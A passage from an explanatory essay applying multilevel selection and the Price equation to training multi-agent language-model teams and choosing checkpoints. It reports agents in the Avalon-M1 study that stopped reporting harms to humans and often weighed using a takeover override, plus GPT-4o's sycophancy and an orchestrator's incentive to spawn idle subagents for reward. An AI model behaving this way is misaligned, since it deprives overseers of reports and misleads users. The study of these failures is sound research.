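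In the original batch, the 0.0375 consists of 0.0135 between runs and 0.024 within them, so the within-run term is now positive. Teammates can therefore earn different rewards without harming the team, provided that the differences reflect each one's contribution.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested the idea on faulty measuring devices. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it, and the goal was to find a subset whose errors cancelled. With 100 agents and 200 time steps, agents with the shared reward had difficulty learning, while agents with the aristocrat utility did best. A simple search that kept the best subset found so far performed between the two. With 1,000 devices, the gap between this search and the agents with the aristocrat utility grew to a factor of up to twenty.

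### Counterfactual credit for language models

Counterfactual credit is hard to assign because it requires finding out what would have happened without a given agent. A developer could repeat each repair job without the tracer, then without the patch writer and so on, but every repeat takes a full run. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) found 56 methods that change how language models receive credit for an outcome, but only four of them were multi-agent methods.

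*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assigning credit in teams that act in a fixed order and share one reward. An agent's credit is the team reward expected after its action minus the reward expected just before it. Both expectations have to include the later agents, which read the action and respond to it.

The method fits a regression to an ordinary batch of runs, modeling the team's reward as a sum of contributions, one from each agent. For each agent, it then samples ways the rest of the team might have continued, both after the action the agent took and after other actions it could have taken. The regression scores these continuations, so the method doesn't require running the task or grading the results again. Each agent's credit includes the direct effect of its own contribution and the indirect effect of changing what later agents do.

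Deshmukh and colleagues first used a simulated task in which they could calculate the true credit. With 16 agents, the mean squared error of COSAC's credit was a thirtieth of the error when every agent received the shared signal. They also measured how much reward each method lost while learning, averaged over many versions of the task. The shared reward lost slightly less than COSAC with two agents (0.116 compared with COSAC's 0.125), but COSAC lost less with ten (0.102 compared with the shared reward's 0.125). Another method, which replays the rest of the run in the real environment, did worse than both at every team size because the extra reward evaluations used up its budget.

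The weak point is the assumption that the agents' contributions can be added together. In a game where two agents score if their choices match in parity (both odd or both even), neither choice has any value alone. COSAC with separate contributions lost 0.144 in this game, more than the 0.104 lost with the shared reward. Adding a term for each pair of choices reduced COSAC's loss to 0.084, but the number of such combinations grows quickly with team size.

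They then trained four small language models to answer science questions in turn, and each model could read the earlier answers. The team was rewarded both for individual models' correct answers and for agreement on the correct answer. Both parts went into a single team score, so changing the balance between them changed how much agreement mattered but not who received the reward.

| Weight on individual correctness | Average reward in training, shared | Average reward in training, COSAC | Final reward, shared | Final reward, COSAC |
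|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (consensus only) | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| 1 (no consensus) | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC learned faster with every mixture, and its lead was largest when agreement counted toward the reward. With only ten questions, none of the differences in final reward is clear.

A programming team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer gave a similar result. Average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with the shared reward. But one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain, and in 22 of 30 comparisons both methods ended at the same reward. So far, the evidence for language models shows that better credit assignment speeds up learning in teams of four, but not that a shared reward leads to a worse team in the end.

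### Selecting policies and motives by different results

In an early experiment, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used individual selection for one part of each agent and group selection for another. It trained a population of 50 agents and drew five for each game. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water source, which earns nothing. In another, Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain, so players who quickly pick every apple ruin the orchard for all five.

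Each agent had a policy network, which chose its moves, and could also have a reward network with only two hidden units. The reward network took in how much each of the five players had recently earned and produced an extra reward, which the developer's algorithm added to the reward the player earned from its own apples. A reward network could, for example, give a player extra reward when the other players did well.

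Reinforcement learning updated the policies within and across games. On a slower timescale, population-based training copied the policies of players that had earned high individual rewards. The experiments differed in how the reward networks evolved and how players met.

| Reward network | Choice of players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total reward near 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest |
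| None | Cooperators with cooperators | No better than random choice |
| One per player, selected on individual return | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per player, selected on individual return | Cooperators with cooperators | Very high reward |
| One for all five players, selected on the group's return | Random | As high as when cooperators met cooperators |

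The condition in the last row matters most because it required no way of recognizing cooperators. It also matched a reward rule that some of the same researchers had earlier designed by hand. Its policies were still selected for individual success, so group selection on motives was strong enough to overcome individual selection on behavior.

This condition made two changes at once. The five players shared a network, and the group's return determined that network's fitness. The Price equation suggests that sharing the network was the more basic change, because it makes selection between networks within a game impossible, as identical weights do. The players' average return is the group's return divided by five, so either measure would rank the networks in the same order.

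Wang and colleagues caution that their setup is not a standard case of multilevel selection, because the policies constantly moved between reward networks. A policy's fitness was a running average over roughly its last thousand games, most of them with different teammates. An analyst could therefore split selection on policies game by game, but could not assign each policy to one group for a whole round of copying. The players also had perfect information about one another's rewards, which agents in the real world would lack.

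Frank lists other algorithms that divide a population into groups to get the benefits of group selection. Later work has also made it possible to adjust how much an agent's reward depends on the rewards of others. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each agent an artificial genotype and added the other agents' rewards to its own, weighted by the fraction $h$ of genes they shared. An agent that cooperated reduced its own reward by $c$ and increased its partner's by $b$. In a population of 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six genes, agents learned to cooperate with partners for whom $hb$ exceeded $c$, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the added rewards, all of them defected.

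The same rule gives another way to set the mixture of rewards for the ten sharers and hoarders. An agent that shares loses 0.3 points, net of its own benefit, and gives each of its nine teammates 0.2. Sharing therefore raises its reward if it counts each teammate's points at more than a sixth of its own, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ above two-thirds. For copies of one model, the similarity $h$ would be 1, which amounts to a fully shared reward.

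### Training only the orchestrator

Developers of large agent systems can also avoid the credit problem by training only one agent. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a Moonshot AI model that can split a task among many subagents working in parallel. Only the orchestrator, which creates the subagents and assigns their work, learned from the reward. The subagents ran on earlier versions of the model whose weights stayed fixed, and the orchestrator received their output as part of its environment.

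The team gave two reasons for freezing the subagents, ambiguous credit and unstable training. Credit is ambiguous because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which subagents did their jobs well. While the subagents are frozen, neither individual nor shared rewards can change their behavior, so they can't learn to work together during this stage.

Even the orchestrator needed rewards for more than the final result. It tended to do everything itself, so the developers rewarded it for creating subagents. With that reward alone, it would have had an incentive to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so they also rewarded it for subtasks that subagents completed. They reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training, which left the quality of the result as the only reward. On broad search tasks, the finished system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent,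 and its score for finding the right items (item-level F1) rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

### One reward for up to nine agents

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, November 2026) tested shared rewards on a much larger scale by training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organization. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All the agents run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and what they have read. All the text they produce in a run receives the same training signal, which is calculated from the reward of the whole run without estimating each agent's contribution. The system ran most tasks 16 times and compared the rewards, as in GRPO.

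Training covered 147 environments and took 200 steps. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, gave organizations a reason to work in parallel. Runs that hired fewer specialists than allowed received a penalty. The average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

So the shared signal was strong enough to learn from, which the Kimi developers had doubted. Common weights probably helped. Suppose one weight controls sharing in all $n$ agents of the earlier example. If the developer subtracts the expected reward and adds up the agents' updates, each run contributes

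$$1.5\,n\,(p - 0.5)^2 .$$

This is never negative. Runs with unusually many sharers score above expectation and make sharing more likely, while runs with unusually few score below expectation and make hoarding less likely. The average contribution is 0.375 at any team size, and the noise relative to that average hardly grows as the team gets larger. Agents with separate weights would each have to pick out their own small effect on the team's score.

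This is a best case, because the weight has the same effect in every role and nothing else affects the reward. A tracer and a test writer need partly different skills, so some of the noise returns. Zarov and colleagues used large batches to deal with it and doubt that the method alone would extend to hundreds of agents. They also cite earlier experiments on the video game StarCraft, in which agents with shared weights and a team reward performed as well as agents trained with methods designed for credit assignment.

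Working as an organization raised the model's score on 12 of the 16 benchmarks scored in percent, and the average gain over all 16 was 3.6 points. With eight hires, the model scored 39.0% on a set of hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent, and 37.0% on professional tasks from the JobBench benchmark, compared with 21.4%. But on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, the organization scored 41.6%, compared with 48.3% for a single agent. In a betting simulation, the organization lost 23% of its money, while a single agent lost 4%.

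Much of the organization's advantage came from doing more work. On the benchmarks where the organization was ahead, a single agent that had to write as much text recovered about four-fifths of the gain. The best of eight separate attempts came within a point of the organization on average. The organization was more clearly ahead on speed, taking about a third as long as the single long attempt and just over half as long as the eight separate ones. The researchers lacked the resources to train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, so it is unclear how much the shared reward added beyond ordinary training.

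The organizations also changed their structure. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Specialists read a lead's work 15 times as often as another colleague's, and the lead did about twice as much of the building as the others. The share of plans that divided the program into components fell from 71% to 36%, while the share that separated building, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%. Reviews of colleagues' work appeared in 40% of runs early in training and 67% at the end. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

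These changes fit a reward with no within-run term. An agent that spends an hour checking a colleague's code loses no reward if the team's result improves. Under individual rewards, a reviewer would need its own points for reviewing. The shared reward didn't create these roles from nothing, however, because the harness (the software through which the agents act) started every team with a chief executive, and the model had learned about human companies in earlier training.

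### Reporting to people outside the team

Zarov and colleagues also tested ten versions of the model, from step 50 to step 200, in situations where a team could cause harm or tell a human about it. The agents almost never did anything harmful, but in two of three scenarios they largely stopped reporting.

| Scenario | Harmful act | Reports to humans |
|---|---|---|
| A team can take control from a human committee | No agent in 300 runs did so | In every run at step 50, in at most 7% from step 100 |
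| A company wants engineers to sign a doctored safety report | At least 99% refused at every step tested | From 68% of engineers at step 50 to 36–38% at steps 165–170, then 68% at step 190 and 53% at step 200 |
| Other agents urge a cyberattack to gain credit on a test | No agent took part | From 77% of runs at step 50 to 20% at step 100, and 0–3% from step 150 |

The agents still noticed the problem. In the takeover scenario, 88% to 98% of agents considered using the override at every step tested. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent thought about alerting the evaluators in almost every run up to step 180, but only in 70% of runs by step 200.

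Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because nothing in training rewarded contact with anyone outside the organization. The split of the policy gradient makes this plausible. A message to an outsider takes time and adds nothing to the team's score, so if such messages came up in training, the between-run term would have been zero or slightly negative. Even if they never came up, training could have strengthened a general habit of dealing with problems inside the team, which could have reduced reporting as a side effect.

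Neither explanation has direct evidence yet. The experiment has no comparison model trained on the same tasks with individual rewards or as a single agent, so the decline might come from reinforcement learning on long tasks in general. Reporting also recovered in the safety-report scenario, so it need not keep falling. Training the same starting model twice, once with shared rewards and once with individual rewards, would separate these possibilities.

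The Avalon result is encouraging evidence that agents can learn from a shared reward in teams of up to nine with common weights. For the weights, the within-run term of the Price equation is zero, so a shared reward also prevents selection for gains at teammates' expense. This result doesn't extend to prompts and memory entries, which can still spread within a team for reasons unrelated to the shared reward.

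A shared reward does not protect people outside the team, because relative to them the team is rewarded as an individual. If the equation is expanded by one more level, with teams as the members of a larger group, a trait could again help each team and harm the whole. In one of Zarov and colleagues' games, agents could keep tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against a rival team or put them into a pool that benefited everyone. The common pool never received more than 1%. But spending against the rival fell from 56% at step 50 to 10–12% at the end, so training did not simply make the agents more hostile to outsiders.

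The shared reward also didn't make agents more willing to rely on others in general. In a stag hunt, where players earn most if enough of them choose the risky option together, the share who chose it fell from 98% to 56%. In a voluntary contribution game without punishment, giving rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended near its starting level of about half. When players could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed at 94% to 97% throughout. Agents that cooperate because they share a score may stop cooperating when their score no longer depends on it.

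Zarov and colleagues plan to reward external reporting in future training. If agents earned a point for every report to a human, they could collect points by raising unfounded alarms. A point for every fault that the tracer reports has the same flaw. The reward would have to depend on whether the report was justified, and someone outside the team would have to judge that.

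## Selecting checkpoints and products

Developers and customers also choose among whole systems, which produces the between-system term of the Price equation. These choices take four main forms. The numbers in the table are only typical orders of magnitude.

| Form of selection | What it copies | Candidates | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | A model's weights and training settings | About 8 to 80 | Every few hours or days |
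| Choice among checkpoints | The saved version that the developer ships or trains further | A few to a few dozen | A few times per training run |
| Comparison tests with users | The version that becomes the default for everyone | Two to a handful | Every few months |
| Adoption and withdrawal | Running copies of the complete product | A few rival products or versions | Adoption all the time, withdrawal rarely |

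### Population-based training

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method with populations of 10 to 80 models. Each model trained by gradient descent with its own learning rate and other settings. In the game experiments, the program checked each model's rank after every one to ten million steps of play. In one version, a model in the bottom 20% received the weights and settings of a randomly chosen model from the top 20%. The program then raised or lowered each copied setting by a fifth.

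If all models go through this check at once, the bottom fifth have a fitness of 0, the top fifth have an average fitness of 2, and the rest have a fitness of 1. The selection term for any trait is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = 0.2\,(\bar z_{\text{top}} - \bar z_{\text{bottom}}).$$

In a large population whose scores follow a bell curve, the mean scores of the top and bottom fifths differ by 2.8 standard deviations, so a single check raises the population's mean score by 0.56 standard deviations. This is strong selection, and a training run can repeat it many times.

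The outer loop can also select for a quality that training in the inner loop doesn't reward. Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models by gradient descent but selected them on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that gradient descent usually can't optimize directly. The test score rose from 22.30 to 22.65.

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the method to eight language models trained with reinforcement learning. Their tests were small and noisy, so they replaced a model only if it ranked in the lowest quarter and trailed the best one by more than a set margin. The table gives accuracy on logic puzzles near the end of training. "Best" and "worst" refer to rank on a separate validation set.

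| Starting settings | Method | Average of eight | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | Independent training | 75.4% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Well tuned | Selection and altered settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Poor | Independent training | 40.9% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Poor | Selection only | 70.1% | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| Poor | Selection and altered settings | 76.4% | 76.7% | 75.8% |

With poor settings, independent training collapsed, but copying the models that were still improving prevented most of the damage. With good settings, the average rose by 2.2 points, but the best model, which a developer would probably ship, gained only 0.1. Copying also made the models more alike, which shrank the difference between best and worst from 5.0 points to 1.1 and left less variance for later selection.

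Both studies selected single models. To apply the method to the repair team, a developer would have to copy all the specialists' weights and prompts together and score the finished repairs, so each check would need many complete runs.

### Choosing the best of a few noisy scores

Neighboring checkpoints resemble each other even without copying, because one descends from the other. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on a set of science questions varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of small models. They also tested how well small models predict which training data will work best for a larger one. Predictions were more reliable on benchmarks where scores differed widely between models relative to how much they fluctuated within a training run. Averaging scores over several checkpoints also helped.

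Small tests add much more noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a project that chose checkpoints using 36 questions. The best scores were 7 to 11 points lower on a 500-question test, although the version that had ranked first in its family stayed first.

The expected benefit of such a choice follows from the same reasoning as for best-of-n sampling. Suppose $G$ candidates have normally distributed true quality with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and the test adds independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$. The winner's score is expected to be $m_G$ of these standard deviations above the average, where $m_G$ is the expected maximum of $G$ standard normal draws. Only a fraction $\sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2)$ of that lead reflects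 true quality, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the lead by this fraction gives

$$E(\text{true gain}) = m_G\,\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}} .$$

| Candidates | True standard deviation | Noise | Winner's apparent lead | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.60 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 4.18 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.40 | 0.14 |

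With five candidates and noise of 2, the true gain is less than half of what a perfect test would give, and four-fifths of the winner's apparent lead is luck. Halving the noise raises the true gain about as much as building 20 candidates instead of five. If the noise comes only from the choice of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions, which usually costs far less than training 15 more systems.

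Similarity between candidates reduces the gain from selection the most. Halving the true standard deviation would halve the gain under a perfect test, but under the noisy one it reduces the gain by almost three-quarters, from 0.52 to 0.14. The formula doesn't include the number of people who will use the winner, so a choice that affects hundreds of millions of users can exert very little selection.

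Suppose five checkpoints have true accuracies around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each answers its own random set of 36 questions. The top scorer is expected to score 10 points above the average, but its true accuracy is expected to be only 0.5 points above average. With 500 questions each, the expected true gain is 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 if the best checkpoint were always chosen.

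If all candidates answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score without changing the ranking. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) includes this shared error in a similar formula for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. The paper's loops reused one test set for many rounds. The final score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On average, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions no longer overstated the gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

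### Selection for whatever the test measures

Companies can greatly reduce sampling noise once they run A/B tests, in which they give two versions to different groups of users and compare the groups' ratings and behavior. With 10,000 ratings for each version and approval near 50%, the standard error of the difference in approval is only 0.7 percentage points. The more serious problem is then that what users approve of may not be what benefits them.

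Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across candidates, between the benefit to users and the true value of whatever the test measures. If the test's errors are unrelated to the benefit, choosing the top scorer changes the expected benefit by

$$\rho\,\sigma_B\,m_G\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the benefit. Suppose $\rho$ is −0.3 for five candidates that have all passed the basic quality tests. With noise twice the true standard deviation, the benefit falls by 0.16 standard deviations. Without noise it falls by 0.35, so a more precise test makes the outcome worse.

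### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

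*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose a version of ChatGPT. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Its results on the standard evaluations also generally looked good.

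The warning came from people who had talked to the model at length. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. OpenAI says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the tone team created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the favorable numbers more weight than the warning. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against the data.

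OpenAI thus used user approval twice, as a reward in training and as a criterion for choosing among the trained versions. An outer loop can't correct an inner loop's error if both rely on the same measure. OpenAI also had its expert testers' judgments, which were a different measure, but gave them too little weight.

In the withdrawal, OpenAI went back only as far as GG, a version from late March, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Product selection copies a whole system at once, so an unwanted trait can survive because it comes with useful ones.

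OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavior problems could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give expert testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Weighing long-term satisfaction would change what the selector measures, which a larger A/B test would not do.

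### How far approval favors agreement

Two studies from 2026 measured whether the people who rate answers favor this kind of behavior. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

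Approval also depended on whether users noticed the harm. It stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but was well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, which they often regretted. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and those users saw no alternative answers, so the study can't establish that they would have preferred the harmful version in a direct comparison.

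A model trained on such preferences need not inherit the bias in full. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, then had a reward model trained on human preferences choose among them. Choosing from more answers neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmful ones by much. The reward model had also learned to favor honesty and harmlessness, which may have offset the users' bias.

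In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people in three preference datasets chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which uses paid workers; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

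For false claims about morality or relationships, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback favors flattery therefore depends on who judges and what they judge, so developers can change the direction of selection by changing either, without abandoning feedback.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how much this pressure can change a model. They trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions either emphasized or played down values chosen as likely to favor flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 updates, the rate of inappropriate agreement differed by only 3.0 points between the two versions. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. A test on users without stored memories could miss this increase.

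### A habit that outlived its product

Withdrawing a product doesn't always remove its traits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality. The reward tended to favor answers that mentioned these creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

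The habit also spread to answers generated without the Nerdy instruction, and developers reused model outputs as examples for later training. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor did.

Retiring a product sets its fitness to zero in the Price equation, but this fitness counts only running copies. The product's outputs can still influence a successor through training data. If one of its habits reappears in the successor this way, an analyst who records only which weights descend from which would count the habit's return as a change in transmission and might miss the retired product's part in it.

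### Selection with foresight

Natural selection acts only on existing variants, and it removes a harmful one only after the harm has affected survival or reproduction. Developers, by contrast, can predict a failure, test for it before release and redesign the system. They can also restore an old version, as OpenAI did within days, whereas natural selection cannot bring back an extinct species. A redesign works through the transmission term, so it can improve a system even when there is only one candidate.

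This suggests that product selection can happen before a disaster, but foresight helps only if it affects the decision. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had recently listed it as a behavior to avoid. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said of some harm to users that it "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Yet no test made that prediction grounds for stopping the launch.

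The company later redesigned its model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and a team of psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns in long conversations. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Selection by customers can thus pressure a company to undo a deliberate improvement.

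Redesign can also make a system worse. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. Xu and colleagues found that using a language-model agent instead of fixed rules to manage the population was still fragile. Hu and Tang used small models, so their result is weak evidence about skilled developers or the strongest models, but it does show that deliberate changes need the same testing as random ones.

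To demonstrate foresight, developers could record before each launch which harmful behaviors they expect from each candidate and how often. Someone else would then measure harmful behavior after release. If the predictions are good, the flagged candidates should misbehave more often than the others, and developers should have missed few serious problems.

The record has to include rejected candidates, or nobody can tell a correct rejection from a false alarm. Developers could test the rejected versions with informed volunteers or on conversations stored with users' permission. They could test redesigns separately by recording the expected effect of each change, then measuring the actual effect on tasks not used in the design. If planned changes succeeded no more often than random changes of similar size, foresight would not be improving the success rate.

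Counting failed launches is too slow a test. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that pace ten launches would take about two years. Even if one launch in five went wrong, all ten would go well by luck 11% of the time. Checking specific predictions is faster because each launch can test dozens of them.

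## Conditions under which selection within systems prevails

The Price equation divides up a change that has already happened. Predicting whether selection within teams will outweigh selection among teams requires a model of how strongly selection acts at each level and how much agents and teams will differ.

### The balance between the levels

A covariance is a slope times a variance, so each selection term combines a strength with an amount of variation. For a trait that helps the group but costs the individual, Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2021), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, give the expected change per generation as

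$$\Delta\bar z \approx s_b v_b - s_w v_w .$$

Selection within systems prevails if $s_w v_w > s_b v_b$. This condition is an approximation that assumes weak selection and copying errors that favor neither direction. The average variance of the trait within groups is $v_w$, and the variance of the group averages is $v_b$. The coefficient $s_w$ is the proportional fall in an individual's fitness, compared with its groupmates, for each unit of its own trait. The coefficient $s_b$ is the proportional rise in a group's mean fitness for each unit of its average trait.

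Biologists often express this through relatedness, $R$, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Dividing both sides by the total variance shows that selection within systems prevails if

$$R < \frac{s_w}{s_w + s_b} .$$

For the sharers and hoarders, whose slopes were −0.5 within systems and 1.5 between systems, this gives the same threshold of 0.25 as before. Relatedness here measures how much more alike teammates are than agents picked at random, whether the similarity comes from common ancestry or something else.

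A developer can use the condition to make a prediction about a new design by assuming that the selection strengths will carry over and calculating the variances from how the new teams will form. Copying errors that favor one direction add the transmission term, which can outweigh selection at both levels.

*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* (de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier, 2013) combined the multilevel Price equation with competition experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Swarming lets a population of these bacteria expand but reduces each cell's own fitness. Selection favored unconditional cooperators only when relatedness was high. Cells that regulated their cooperation were more robust because they benefited from expansion without the large loss of fitness. By analogy, an agent that posts results only when teammates need them would have a lower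 $s_w$ than one that posts everything.

### Group size and mutation

Takeuchi and colleagues' model shows where the two variances come from. A population of $M$ replicators, which could be molecules or cells, is divided into groups. Each generation consists of $M$ copies of replicators from the previous one, and fitter replicators are more likely to be copied. Each copy stays in its parent's group, so there is no migration between groups. A mutation shifts a copy's trait up or down with probability $\mu$, and these shifts have variance $\sigma^2$. A group splits at random when it exceeds $N$ members.

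The researchers simulated 500,000 replicators with many combinations of $N$ and $\mu$ and recorded whether average altruism rose or fell. Larger groups and more mutation both favored selection within groups. The two levels balanced along a line where

$$N \propto \mu^{-\alpha},$$

and the exponent $\alpha$ depended on the strength of selection and the kind of trait.

The effect of group size follows from how chance redistributes variation. Let an average group have $n$ members. Mutation adds $\mu\sigma^2$ to the variance within groups each generation, while random copying removes about a fraction $1/n$ of it. These balance when

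$$v_w \approx n\,\mu\,\sigma^2 .$$

Random copying makes the members of a group more alike and also makes the group's average drift away from those of other groups. This drift adds about $v_w/n$ to the variance between groups each generation, which equals $\mu\sigma^2$ regardless of group size. Increasing the group size therefore increases the variance within groups without increasing the variance between them.

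The effect of mutation depends on what limits $v_b$. If selection is extremely weak, only chance removes variance between groups, so $v_b$ and $v_w$ are both proportional to $\mu$, their ratio stays the same, and $\alpha$ is zero. If selection is somewhat stronger, it removes the variance between groups at a rate proportional to $s_b v_b^{3/2}$. This loss balances the inflow of $\mu\sigma^2$ when $v_b$ is proportional to $\mu^{2/3}$. Since $v_w$ is still proportional to $\mu$, extra mutation now favors selection within groups, and $\alpha$ is one-third. An eightfold increase in mutation then halves the group size at which the two levels balance.

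The simulations agree fairly well with this reasoning. The variance between groups grew as $\mu^{0.98}$ when selection strength was one in a million, and as $\mu^{0.62}$ when it was one in a hundred. The predicted exponents were 1 and 0.67. The calculation breaks down when selection is strong. Earlier simulations by the same researchers gave an $\alpha$ of about one-half.

Traits with only two values behave differently. If mutation switches a replicator between altruist and cheater, it pulls the average of every group toward one-half, which makes groups more alike and their members less alike. Under weak selection, $\alpha$ is then close to 1, and it falls as selection gets stronger. Motoo Kimura had derived the weak-selection case in the 1980s. In terms of the average group size, the levels balance at

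$$n \approx \frac{s_b}{4\,s_w\,\mu} .$$

With equal strengths and a mutation rate of 1%, that is about 25 members. With a rate of 5%, it is only about five.

Agents have both yes-or-no traits, such as whether a prompt contains an instruction to post only checked results, and traits that vary by degree, such as the share of results an agent checks. If the model applies to agents, frequent rewriting of prompts endangers the instruction more than it endangers small differences in checking rates. But the model describes short-term change with constant strengths, and it assumes that mutations are unbiased, which they probably aren't when a language model rewrites the prompts.

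*Evolutionarily stable disequilibrium* (Takeuchi, Kaneko and Hogeweg, 2016) describes an earlier model of primitive cells, in which selection within cells conflicts strongly with selection among them. Each cell contains molecules that can either help to copy others or get copied themselves, and it divides when it reaches a size limit. When the limit was below 650 particles, selection among cells kept the molecules helping to copy others. When it was above 5,600, selection within cells prevailed and the cells died out.

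Between those limits, the population average looked steady even though every surviving lineage fluctuated. A cell grew and divided until its molecules became too selfish, and then it shrank. About one in a hundred shrinking cells recovered, because the few molecules left in it happened to be helpful. When the researchers destroyed small cells early, which should have strengthened selection among cells, the population died out at any limit above 1,100. Discarding every failing team immediately could do similar harm if some of them would have recovered from a few good memory entries, although developers can also write new entries, and the cells had no equivalent.

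### The number of groups and movement between them

Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, found a condition that includes the number of competing groups. A cooperator pays a cost $c$ and provides a benefit $b$, which the other members of its group share. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and offspring stay in the group. When a group reaches $n$ members, it occasionally splits in two and one of the $m$ groups disappears. Otherwise a random member dies. Selection favors a new cooperator in a population of defectors if

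$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{n}{m} .$$

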